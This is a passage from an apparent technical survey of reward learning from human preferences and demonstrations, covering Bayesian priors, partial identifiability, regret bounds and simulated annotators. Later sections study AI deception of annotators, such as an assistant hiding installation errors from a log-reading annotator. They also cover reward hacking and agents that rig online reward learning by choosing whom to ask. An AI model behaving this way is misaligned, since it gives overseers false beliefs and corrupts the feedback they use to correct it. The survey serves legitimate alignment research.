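The demonstrations also stay permanently in the agent's replay buffer, a store of past steps that the agent repeatedly samples in small batches to learn. The buffer keeps only the latest million of the agent's own steps. If the demonstrations were discarded in the same way, they would be gone after about 2 per cent of the training. They make up only 1 to 7 per cent of a full buffer, so they get a bonus that makes them more likely to be sampled.

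The replay buffer stores no rewards. Each time the agent draws a batch, the current reward model calculates them. This avoids the out-of-date rewards that led Christiano and colleagues to choose algorithms without a replay buffer.

### Answers without an annotator

In some experiments the demonstrations also train the reward model. The program matches each of the 1,000 clips in the first 500 pairs with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration clip as preferred. This adds 1,000 comparisons to the annotator's 500 without taking more human time.

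The assumption behind these automatic labels, that any 1.7 seconds of the expert's play is better than any 1.7 seconds of the agent's early play, is often false. The expert may be standing still, waiting for an obstacle to pass, while the agent, which has just learned to copy the expert, is doing something useful. The labels could still be right on average, and the reward model already allows for 10 per cent of answers being random.

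The automatic labels also add information that the score does not contain. A synthetic annotator rates two clips as equal if neither earns any points, which is usually the case in Montezuma's Revenge. The automatic label still ranks the demonstration higher, so the reward model can learn to favour the rooms the expert went through on the way to the points. This may be why the labels helped in the games that are hardest to explore. They did harm in Breakout because the expert never used the best trick in the game, sending the ball through a gap so that it bounces around behind the wall of bricks.

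Ibarz and colleagues note that this resembles generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour the network cannot tell apart from the expert's. In their method, however, the program automatically ranks the expert above only the agent's first clips, not above its later play, when the agent may be the better player.

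This design needs an expert whose actions are worth copying almost everywhere. It also needs recordings that match what the agent sees, as Ibarz and colleagues found by accident. They had blanked out the on-screen score so the agent could not read it, but the blanked area in the recordings was slightly misaligned with the one in the agent's game. In the games that depend most on demonstrations, the agent's score fell to zero.

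### Demonstrations as a prior

Fifty million steps of Atari is about 930 hours of play, which is unrealistic for a physical robot with a person standing next to it. Palan and colleagues therefore designed DemPref to learn from very little data. It uses the weighted sum of features from inverse reinforcement learning, $R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, so the robot only has to learn a few weights. The designer chooses the features in advance, and for a robot arm they might be the distance to the goal, the height above the table and the distance to an obstacle.

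DemPref does not copy the demonstrator's actions. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible set of weights, and treats a demonstration as evidence about the weights. Before any demonstration, all weight vectors of length 1 or less are equally likely. After demonstrations $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, the belief becomes

$$b^0(w) \propto P(w) \, \exp\Big(\beta \, w \cdot \sum_{i} \Phi(\xi_i)\Big),$$

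where $\beta$, the rationality coefficient, has the same meaning as in inverse reinforcement learning. The person then compares clips, and each answer multiplies the belief by the Bradley-Terry probability of that answer.

Suppose a robot's trajectories have two features, speed and height, and only two sets of weights are possible. Under $A = (1,0)$ the person cares only about speed, and under $B = (0,1)$ only about height. Each starts with a probability of 0.5. The person gives a demonstration with features $(3,2)$, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

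The demonstration has a reward of 3 under $A$ and 2 under $B$. Multiplied by $\beta$, these become 1.5 and 1, so the belief in $A$ is

$$\frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5}+e^{1}} = \frac{4.48}{4.48+2.72} = 0.62.$$

Next the person compares a clip with features $(2,0)$ with one with features $(0,2)$ and prefers the fast one. Someone with weights $A$ would give this answer with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$, and someone with weights $B$ with probability 0.12. The new belief in $A$ is

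$$\frac{0.62 \times 0.88}{0.62 \times 0.88 + 0.38 \times 0.12} = 0.92.$$

The comparison changed the belief much more than the demonstration did, partly because $\beta$ was low and partly because the demonstration scored well on both features, while the comparison set one feature against the other.

The belief also depends on the number of demonstrations. The formula treats them as independent, so three demonstrations with features $(3,2)$ would raise $A$ to 0.82. If the person actually cares about height but the controls make it hard to lift the arm, all three demonstrations share the same fault, and the robot becomes more confident in the wrong answer. A comparison can help correct this. If the person prefers the high clip to the fast one, $A$ falls from 0.82 to 0.38. But comparisons must first correct the error that the demonstrations introduced, and Palan and colleagues suspect this is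 why three demonstrations worked less well than one for a simulated robot arm.

Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, extends the same update to rewards that are not weighted sums and uses separate rationality coefficients for demonstrations and comparisons. This makes sense because someone who is bad with a joystick can still be a good judge. In practice, the reward function has to stay simple because keeping a probability for every possible setting of a large neural network's weights is infeasible.

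### The missing term

The formula for $b^0$ leaves something out. If better trajectories are exponentially more likely, the probability of a demonstration is

$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, w \cdot \Phi(\xi))}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\xi'} \exp(\beta \, w \cdot \Phi(\xi')),$$

where the sum covers every trajectory that the person could have demonstrated. Bayes' rule allows constants to be dropped, but $Z(w)$ is different for different weights, so it is not a constant. Palan and colleagues and Bıyık and colleagues both drop it.

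Leaving out $Z(w)$ can reverse the conclusion. In the example, suppose the robot can follow only three trajectories, with features $(3,2)$, $(10,0)$ and $(0,2)$. A person who cared only about speed would almost certainly have demonstrated the one with a speed of 10. With $Z(w)$ included, the demonstration $(3,2)$ therefore lowers the belief in $A$ from 0.5 to 0.06. The shortened formula raises it to 0.62 because it compares only the demonstration's own features, 3 and 2, and doesn't account for how much speed the person passed up.

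The shortened formula also depends on where a feature's zero is set. If the designer measured height from a point two units lower, the demonstration would have features $(3,4)$ and the belief in $A$ would be 0.38, although the robot had done the same thing. If the formula includes $Z(w)$, the shift cancels, as it does in comparisons.

Omitting $Z(w)$ is understandable, since a real robot has too many possible trajectories to sum over. It does no harm if $Z(w)$ is about the same for all plausible weights, and the comparisons that follow can correct a poor prior. Still, the belief after the demonstrations is better understood as a rough bias towards weights that point in the same direction as the demonstrated features than as a true probability.

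### Why the demonstrations come first

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot that chooses its own questions should watch the demonstrations before asking any. Suppose four reward functions are equally likely, and a demonstration will show whether the right one is among the first two or the last two. If the robot asks its question first, it may ask exactly that. The demonstration then adds no information, and the robot has one bit and two remaining candidates. If it watches first, it can ask which of the remaining two is right, which gives it a second bit and identifies the reward function.

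The proof generalises this. It measures information, $I$, as the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights $w$. Let $D$ be the demonstrations, $\tilde q$ the answers to questions the robot chose before seeing $D$, and $q^*$ the answers to questions it chose after seeing $D$.

1. The information in two pieces of evidence is the information in one plus whatever the other adds to it. It makes no difference which of them the robot receives first.
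2. The robot that asks first therefore gains $I(w; D) + I(w; \tilde q \mid D)$ in total.
3. The robot that watches first gains $I(w; D) + I(w; q^* \mid D)$.
4. The term $I(w; D)$ is the same in both. The robot that watches first could have asked the other robot's questions, and it picks the questions that add most to what the demonstrations have shown. Its second term is therefore at least as large.

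The proof assumes that the person would give the same demonstration whether or not any questions came before it, which rules out someone who works out what they want while answering. It also assumes that each answer depends only on the weights and the current question, and that the robot's model of the person is correct, because the robot uses that model to calculate the information. Finally, it assumes that the demonstrations are passive, meaning that the robot doesn't choose what is demonstrated. If the robot could request a demonstration of a particular situation, the request would be a kind of question too, and the proof would not show which should come first.

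Step 4 needs the most care. It follows immediately if the robot asks a single question or plans its whole series of questions optimally. Planning ahead is computationally intractable, so the robot of Bıyık and colleagues picks whichever question it expects to be most informative right now. They acknowledge that this shortcut has no guarantee for this measure of information. Over several questions, a robot that watched demonstrations first could in principle end up asking a worse series of questions than one that asked first. In their simulations, watching first was consistently better, but only slightly.

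The theorem also concerns expected information, so a misleading demonstration can still lead the robot to ask useless questions. And it does not explain why Ibarz and colleagues put demonstrations first, because their program picks clips at random and cannot benefit from knowing what to ask. They do so to get the agent to behave in ways worth asking about.

### Keeping the demonstration among the options

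The basic version of DemPref uses the demonstration only to shape the prior. Palan and colleagues also describe a variant, iterated correction, that includes it in the preference questions. The robot shows two new trajectories together with the demonstration, and the person ranks all three. The favourite replaces the demonstration in the next question. The person therefore always has at least one sensible option, even if both new trajectories are poor.

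A ranking needs an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, the Plackett-Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best of all the options, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If three trajectories have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of ranking them in that order is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} = 0.67 \times 0.73 = 0.49.$$

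A ranking of three is more informative than a choice of the best one, which reveals nothing about how the other two compare.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Comparisons, rankings and demonstrations all appear here as noisy choices of something with a high reward. In 2020 Jeon, Milli and Dragan turned this into a general theory called reward-rational choice. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, summarise it in one formula. A person chooses an option $C$ from a set of options $\mathcal S$, and each option stands for a trajectory $\psi(C)$. The probability of the choice is

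$$P(C \mid \mathcal S) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\psi(C)))}{\sum_{C' \in \mathcal S} \exp(\beta R(\psi(C')))}.$$

In a comparison, the person chooses between two clips, and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. In a demonstration, the person chooses from everything they could have done. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen a trajectory in which it stops over one in which it carries on. Someone who pushes a robot's arm aside has chosen one push out of all possible pushes. Even the state of a room when the robot enters it can count as a choice, because the people who live there left it that way. Once each kind of feedback has a probability, a designer can multiply the probabilities and learn one reward from all the feedback.

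The theory shows what people's behaviour could reveal, but it is often hard to use. The denominator for a demonstration is the same sum $Z(w)$ that DemPref leaves out. An Atari agent has 18 actions to choose from at each step, so 100 steps, or less than seven seconds of play, allow more than $10^{125}$ action sequences. Brown and colleagues note that designers get around this by using linear rewards, a small number of states or sampling. They also object that a single choice cannot express a ranking, or the judgement that something is an example of what *not* to do.

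### Orderings in place of choices

LEOPARD compares a demonstration only with trajectories that the system has recorded. It represents feedback as partial orderings, which rank some trajectories above others but may leave some pairs unranked. Good demonstrations rank above everything the agent has done, and bad demonstrations rank below it. If the person has also ranked the demonstrations against each other, the ordering includes that ranking. Each comparison forms its own small ordering, so an annotator who contradicts an earlier answer does not create an impossible list.

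To score an ordering, LEOPARD treats each trajectory as a choice from a set that contains the trajectory itself and everything ranked below it, much as in the Plackett-Luce model. With orderings $<_j$ and recorded trajectories $\tau_i$, the likelihood is

$$P = \prod_{i,j} \frac{\exp(\beta_j R(\tau_i))}{\exp(\beta_j R(\tau_i)) + \sum_{k:\, \tau_k <_j \tau_i} \exp(\beta_j R(\tau_k))}.$$

A trajectory with nothing below it contributes a factor of 1. The reward $R$ can be any neural network. The sum in the denominator has one term for each recorded trajectory below $\tau_i$, so a computer can calculate it exactly.

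Suppose the reward model assigns a reward of 3 to a good demonstration, 1 and 0 to two of the agent's trajectories, and −1 to a bad demonstration, with $\beta = 1$. The good demonstration ranks above the other three and contributes a factor of 0.83. The agent's trajectories rank above only the bad demonstration and contribute factors of 0.88 and 0.73. The product is 0.535, and the loss, its negative logarithm, is 0.63.

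That is less than $\log 2$, or 0.693, which is enough to show that the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Suppose it had one pair wrong, so that $\tau_a$ should rank below $\tau_b$ but has at least as high a reward. The factor for $\tau_b$ has $\exp(\beta R(\tau_b))$ as its numerator, and its denominator is the same number plus $\exp(\beta R(\tau_a))$, a term at least as large. The factor is therefore at most one half and adds at least $\log 2$ to the loss. No factor is greater than 1, so the others can't lower the loss, and the total would be at least $\log 2$.

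Brown and colleagues prove more generally that if the loss is at most $\epsilon$, every pair in an ordering differs by at least $-\log(e^\epsilon - 1)/\beta$ in the right direction. For a loss of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 1, the gap is at least 2.25.

In practice the guarantee will rarely apply, because it requires the loss summed over all the feedback to be below $\log 2$. With 1,000 comparisons, the average loss per comparison would have to be below 0.0007. A single contradiction makes this impossible: if an annotator prefers $x$ to $y$ and later $y$ to $x$, those two answers alone add at least $2 \log 2$ to the loss. LEOPARD also minimises a rescaled version of the loss during training, to balance the different kinds of feedback, so a training loss below $\log 2$ does not by itself show that the guarantee applies.

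The result is more useful as a reason to prefer this likelihood to simpler ones. Brown and colleagues consider three behaviours, with $C$ best, $B$ second and $A$ worst, and demonstrations of $B$ and $C$. A simpler likelihood would use only the probability that the person chooses *some* demonstrated behaviour. A reward of 10 for $C$, 0 for $A$ and −5 for $B$ makes this probability almost 1, because the reward for $C$ is so much higher than the others, and it also agrees with the ranking of the two demonstrations. But an agent that has not yet discovered $C$ would learn to prefer $A$ to $B$, the opposite of what the person showed. LEOPARD scores $B$ separately against $A$, so this mistake alone adds about 5 to the loss.

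In each round of LEOPARD, the agent acts, the annotator compares some clips, the new trajectories join the pool, and the reward model trains on everything collected so far, including the demonstrations, until its loss levels off. The loss also penalises jumps in reward from one step to the next, which makes the rewards easier for the agent to learn from. Brown and colleagues say that the common practice of training a reward model on demonstrations and then adjusting it with comparisons may make it lose what it learned only from the demonstrations. LEOPARD did better than that practice in their simulations.

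However, this approach makes a stronger assumption about the demonstrator than the automatic labels in Atari do, because it ranks good demonstrations above the agent's *future* behaviour as well as its past. If the agent comes to outperform the demonstrator, this ordering is wrong, and training on it lowers the reward for the agent's best work. Comparisons can counteract this, but only among the agent's own clips. Brown and colleagues had the equivalent problem with bad demonstrations. In Cliff Walking, a small test problem in which the agent has to avoid a drop, an untrained agent falls off so often that its behaviour can be as bad as the bad demonstrations. For that problem, they removed the rule that ranks the agent above the bad demonstrations and kept only the rules that rank good demonstrations above both.

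## What can be proved about learned rewards

Some rewards would remain indistinguishable even if an annotator answered every possible question. This is harmless if those rewards favour the same behaviour, but sometimes they favour opposite behaviour.

### Rewards that fit the same answers

The simplest case is an added constant, which led Christiano and colleagues to normalise their predictors. Adding $c$ to the reward at every step adds $nc$ to the totals of two $n$-step clips, so the difference between the totals stays the same, and so does every predicted answer.

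In Mountain Car, each step earns −1, so every 25-step clip totals −25, and an annotator who answers strictly by the true reward calls every pair of clips a tie. Rewards of 0 or +1 per step would also make every pair a tie. But with −1 the best policy drives to the top as fast as possible, and with 0 all policies are equally good. With +1 the best policy never reaches the top, because a car that gets there after 120 steps earns 120, while one that rocks in the valley until the run stops at 200 steps earns 200. An annotator who compared whole runs would rule out +1 by preferring the 120-step run to the 200-step one.

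Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same ambiguity in reward models for language models. If annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, the unknown constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The best answer to each prompt remains the best, but an answer that scores 3 on one prompt may not be better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

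The scale of the reward is easier to recover because the annotator makes mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap in reward of 1 between two clips means the annotator chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88 per cent. The designer can therefore estimate the gap from how often the annotator errs, but only if the annotator's noise level is known. Otherwise, large rewards with a careless annotator produce the same pattern of choices as small rewards with a careful one. This uncertainty is usually harmless, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes the best policy.

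An annotator who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of the outcomes, which may not be enough to choose the best action. Suppose the annotator always prefers a clean landing to a stumble and a stumble to a fall. Rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0 fit this order, and so do 2, 0.5 and 0. A robot has to choose between a cautious jump that always ends in a stumble and a bold one that is equally likely to end in a landing or a fall. The bold jump is worth 1 on average, so the cautious jump is better under the first set of rewards and the bold jump is better under the second. If the annotator's choices instead followed the Bradley-Terry model, they would distinguish the two sets. Under the first, the annotator would choose the landing over the stumble 62 per cent of the time and the stumble over the fall 82 per cent of the time, and under the second these percentages would be reversed.

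### What demonstrations leave open

Ng and Russell faced the difficulty that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, so further demonstrations can't rule it out. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list criteria that later algorithms added, such as matching the expert's average features or maximising entropy. These criteria select one of the rewards that fit, but the choice comes from the algorithm's designer, not the demonstrations.

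It is possible to rule out the zero reward by assuming that the demonstrator picks at random among equally good actions. A person with zero reward would then act at random, which a steady driver clearly doesn't. But other ambiguities survive. Imagine a game in which the player climbs a ladder to reach a key. A designer could pay 1 for each rung climbed and take 1 back for each rung descended. Going up and down earns nothing, and if the designer also settles the account when the run ends, the payments cancel over the whole run. An expert would play the same way with or without them, so demonstrations cannot show whether the expert values the rungs or only the key. This is potential shaping. In general it adds

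$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ gives each state a value (here, the height on the ladder) and $\gamma$ is the rate at which the agent discounts future reward. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it never changes the best policy.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what each kind of feedback leaves undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data. The table combines its theorems with the two cases derived above: clips of the same length, and demonstrations known only to be optimal.

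| Feedback | What stays undetermined | Can this change the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps | No |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of one length | At least a constant per step | Yes, if runs vary in length |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping; rewards for steps the agent can never reach | No |
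| Error-free comparisons of complete runs | The same, plus the scale and sometimes more | Yes, if outcomes are uncertain |
| Noisy demonstrations | Potential shaping; how reward is divided among chance outcomes; unreachable steps | No |
| Demonstrations known only to be optimal | Many rewards, including zero everywhere | Yes |

The result for clips of any length is so strong because it allows comparisons that nobody asks people to make, such as whether a single step is better than an empty clip. With a Bradley-Terry annotator, the answers to that question would reveal the step's exact reward. Skalse and colleagues also stress that the results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

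How a reward is divided among chance outcomes matters when the environment changes. Suppose a jump succeeds half the time. A reward of 10 for landing and −6 for falling averages 2, and so does −6 for landing and 10 for falling. Demonstrations depend only on the average, so they fit both. On a new robot that lands 90 per cent of its jumps, the first reward makes a jump worth 8.4 and the second makes it worth −4.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from demonstrations can take any average value wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. Comparisons avoid this problem, since the annotator sees whether the robot landed.

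They also prove that two kinds of feedback together leave less uncertainty about the reward than either alone, as long as neither already contains all the information in the other. In Mountain Car, comparisons of equal-length clips are consistent with a reward of −1, 0 or +1 per step, and a demonstration of a quick drive to the top rules out +1. But unlimited comparisons of clips of any length would determine the reward by themselves, so demonstrations would add nothing. Combining the two therefore helps mostly when feedback is scarce or restricted, and when the agent needs help reaching situations worth judging.

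### When fitting the answers works

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows how fast a learned reward approaches the true reward as the number of comparisons grows, for rewards that are a weighted sum of $d$ known features. With $n$ comparisons, the error of the best-fitting weights shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve it. This error counts only differences that appear in the comparisons. If no two compared clips differed in speed, the weight on speed could be wrong by any amount without adding to the error.

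Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to general reward functions, including neural networks, trained on a fixed set of comparisons. They prove that the agent can come close to any chosen target policy, with these conditions:

- The annotator's answers follow the assumed choice model, for example Bradley-Terry.
- The true reward is one of the functions that the reward model can represent.
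- Rewards stay within a known range.
- The comparisons cover the kind of trajectory that the target policy produces.

The range of total rewards matters because an annotator who sees a very large difference gives the same answer almost every time, which reveals little about its size. Raising the largest possible difference from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons in the guarantee by about 870. That number is an upper limit, so far fewer comparisons may be enough in practice.

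Coverage is harder to satisfy. Suppose the clips come from an agent that picks one of two actions at random, while the target policy always picks the right one. At any single step, the right action is twice as common under the target policy as in the data, but a sequence of 25 right actions is $2^{25}$ times as common, or about 34 million. Zhan and colleagues prove that, because the annotator judges whole trajectories, good coverage of single steps is not enough for any algorithm in the worst case. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that learning from stored comparisons is strictly harder than learning from stored rewards.

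The worst case assumes that trajectories have nothing in common. If the reward depends on a few shared features, the agent can learn about an unseen trajectory from similar ones, and the coverage requirement can be much weaker. Researchers are still working out when this happens. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) addresses this question by breaking a policy's loss into errors at single steps.

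### A small error in the wrong place

The usual measure of failure is regret, the true reward of the best policy minus that of the trained policy. A reward model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still lead to high regret.

Suppose a robot can walk, stand or dive to the ground, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −5. The reward model has learned the first two correctly but gives diving a reward of 2. In the training clips, the robot dives 0.1 per cent of the time and otherwise walks or stands equally often. Only about one comparison in 500 includes a dive, so the mistake raises the average loss from 0.636 to just 0.640. The mistake would hardly show up in a validation set drawn from the same clips. But an agent trained on this reward model dives every time. It earns −5 instead of 1, a regret of 6, which is the largest possible.

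If dives were a hundred times rarer, the excess loss would be a hundred times smaller, but the regret would still be 6. Any limit on the average training error, however strict, would therefore allow the same failure if the dangerous behaviour were rare enough.

More data doesn't necessarily help. Zhu and colleagues give a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises the best-fitting reward earns on average at least 0.1 less than the best policy, however many comparisons are used to fit the reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a general bound on regret in terms of the reward model's error on the labelled data and a coverage factor. If rewards are bounded, the error is too, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large, so the paper concentrates on choosing which outputs to label.

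One remedy is pessimism, which scores each policy by the least favourable of the reward functions that fit the answers nearly as well as the best one. In the example, if the data include hardly any dives, these functions might put the reward for diving anywhere from −6 to 3. A pessimistic agent assumes −6 and walks. In the four-action problem, Zhu and colleagues show that the loss of a pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

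Pessimism helps because the data only need to cover the good policy, not every policy that a mistaken reward might recommend. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) defines both kinds of coverage and shows that covering only the good policy can be much easier. However, a pessimistic agent also avoids unfamiliar behaviour that people would have liked. Exact pessimism is also computationally hard in general, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge. Designers of language models commonly use a simpler substitute, a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a justification for this penalty.

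Online feedback is another remedy. Once the agent starts diving, dives appear in the clips and the annotator can reject them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee for one such method, which corrects an existing reward by comparing trajectories from a trusted policy with those from the policy that the current reward favours. Total regret over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so the average per round falls towards zero. The proof assumes that the reward is linear and that the agent finds the best policy for each version of it, though the paper notes that training may not find that policy.

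### When the annotator judges something else

All these guarantees assume that the choice model is correct, but if annotators deviate from it only slightly, the damage can be limited. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) assumes a limit on the total deviation in their answers. It gives an algorithm whose regret bound depends on that limit and proves that no algorithm can do fundamentally better.

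Some departures are systematic, though. The Bradley-Terry model for clips assumes that annotators add up the rewards earned *during* each clip. But an annotator probably prefers a clip of a robot approaching a treasure to one of it walking away, even if it reaches the treasure in neither, because the approaching robot seems more likely to reach it later. The reward model then learns to reward being near the treasure.

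Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, proves that an agent can earn the lowest possible average reward when its reward model confuses means with ends. Suppose an agent has to wait about 1,000 steps before it can enter a halfway state, where the true reward is −1 per step. From there it can move on to a goal with a reward of 100, which sends it back to the start. Repeating this circuit earns about 0.1 per step. Suppose also that the reward model gives the halfway state a reward of 5 because people like to see the agent close to the goal. Under the model, staying there earns 5 per step and the full circuit earns only about 0.1, so the agent stays and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible. The theorem shows that even a slight confusion of means with ends has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. Van Roy describes an agent in Montezuma's Revenge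 that got stuck in much the same way, at the top of a ladder on the route to a key.

The harm from people judging clips by their prospects at the end depends partly on where the clips start. If both start from the same state, judging this way amounts to potential shaping, so a harmless reward can fit the answers. That reward no longer fits in general when the clips start from different states, as random clips usually do. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a different solution, a choice model that adds the expected future reward from the clip's last state and learns it together with the reward. Experiments with annotators would have to test whether people choose this way.

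### An agent that can steer what it learns

Online feedback fills gaps in the data, but it also lets the agent's behaviour affect which reward it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that knows how its reward will be learned and plans accordingly.

In one example, a child will pursue whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1, because banking is easier. The mother would recommend banking and the father medicine. A child who wants the highest reward asks the mother, and so chooses the goal instead of learning it. The child would ask her even if doing so lost 1 point under either career, since 9 is still more than 1. Yet whichever career is right, the child would have scored higher on it by asking the father.

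Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the average reward function it expects to learn. They prove that for every riggable process, there is some relabelling of the possible rewards that makes the agent's best plan certain to be worse than another plan under every possible reward.

An unriggable process is safer but can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white and is rewarded for a white win, or plays black and is rewarded for a black win. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards but not the sides. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the average reward function hasn't changed, but the program now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

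The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the right reward depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change. For example, if both parents always agree, it doesn't matter which one the child asks. Any uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The reverse holds, as far as the average learned reward is concerned, if the set of possible environments is large enough.

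Armstrong and colleagues also tested a small simulated agent that could collect money, collect a stethoscope or ask a parent. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking. It remained undecided between the two careers and took the money, expecting 4.9 points but earning −0.1 by the correct reward. An agent with a counterfactual rule earned 0.9. Its reward was based on what the mother would have said if the agent had walked straight to her, so its actions could not change that reward.

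The counterfactual rule requires a precise definition of what counts as asking, and of much else, before training starts. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Preventing rigging therefore conflicts with the main advantage of online feedback, which is that people can correct the process as it runs. The result applies to agents that can predict their own training and plan around it. It does not show that the agents of Christiano and colleagues or Ibarz and colleagues steer their annotators, because those agents train on the current reward model and their objective does not reward them for changing the next one.

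### Annotators who see only part of what happened

An agent can also mislead annotators without planning to. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an assistant that installs software while the annotator sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. An empty log may then mean that the assistant hid a failed installation or that it never tried to install anything.

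Suppose a failure with a visible error is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. An annotator who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure values the log at −0.6. Hiding the error therefore looks 4.4 points better than showing it, although it is actually 1 point worse. The annotator would prefer the visible error only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83 per cent.

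Lang and colleagues prove that such failures take one of two forms. Let $J$ be the average true reward of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average reward that the annotator believes it earned. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the annotator overestimates a trajectory, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate one, so that

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-.$$

With unlimited comparisons, training produces a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose this policy isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal policy doesn't maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$. The proof then goes as follows:

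1. The trained policy looks better than the optimal one, so its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher.
2. It is really worse, so its $J$ is lower.
3. The difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is therefore larger for the trained policy, which means that $E^+$ is larger, $E^-$ is smaller, or both.
4. If $E^+$ is larger, the policy looks better partly because the annotator overestimates it more. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. If $E^-$ is smaller, the policy has given up true reward to avoid being underestimated, which they call overjustification.

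Hiding errors is deceptive inflation. An assistant overjustifies when, for example, it fills the log with details the user doesn't want because a suspicious annotator would otherwise assume it had done nothing. Making annotators more sceptical can therefore replace deceptive inflation with overjustification. A policy counts as deceptive if it scores better by leaving people with false beliefs, whether or not it intends to.

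If the designer knows what the annotator believes on seeing each log, the system can account for those beliefs when it learns the reward. In four small tests with a synthetic annotator, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training with the correct model of the annotator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of these three successes to luck, because the annotator's answers had not determined the reward. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the answers determine only an average value for the two cases. A reward that strongly favours hiding would fit the answers equally well. When the answers do determine the reward, a theorem shows that small mistakes about the annotator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned reward.

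Nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. If an annotator approves of a clip because they wrongly believe the hand grasped the ball, the system should attribute the approval to grasping. The remaining ambiguity disappears if the annotator's beliefs vary enough. If the annotator always believes that a grasp was either both firm and gentle or neither, their answers reveal only the combined value of the two features. One clip in which the grasp looks firm but rough would separate the two values. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to represent people's beliefs, but they have not tested the idea.

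### From theorems to trained networks

Both Skalse and colleagues and Lang and colleagues assume a finite number of states and unlimited feedback, and most of the results also assume that the agent finds the best policy for its reward. Neural networks trained on a few hundred answers meet none of these conditions. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that, even when the agent can see its true reward, sharp and complete results on how much data reinforcement learning needs exist only for relatively basic settings.

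The backflip experiment shows how far the guarantees are from practice. Its reward model had about 5,000 adjustable weights and learned from 900 comparisons. If each weight counted as a feature in the bound of Zhu and colleagues, $\sqrt{d/n}$ would be about 2.4, too large to guarantee anything useful, yet the Hopper learned to flip. Training a network tends to produce some reward functions rather than others that fit equally well. This bias evidently helped, but none of these theorems describes it. A designer also can't check whether a network can represent the true reward, because nobody could write that reward down.

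The examples of failure are more directly useful, because a single counterexample can show that a low training error or a high validation score does not guarantee a good policy. They also suggest testing a reward model on the kind of behaviour the policy will produce. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports this with experiments on language models. Accuracy on the training prompts was a much better guide to which reward model would train the best policy than accuracy on a general benchmark, which correlated negatively with the policy's improvement.

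## Experiments with simulated annotators

Apart from the theorems, most of the evidence for the method comes from experiments, many of which use a program instead of a person to compare clips. The simplest synthetic annotator adds up the true reward in each clip and chooses the clip with the higher total, or declares a tie if the totals are equal.

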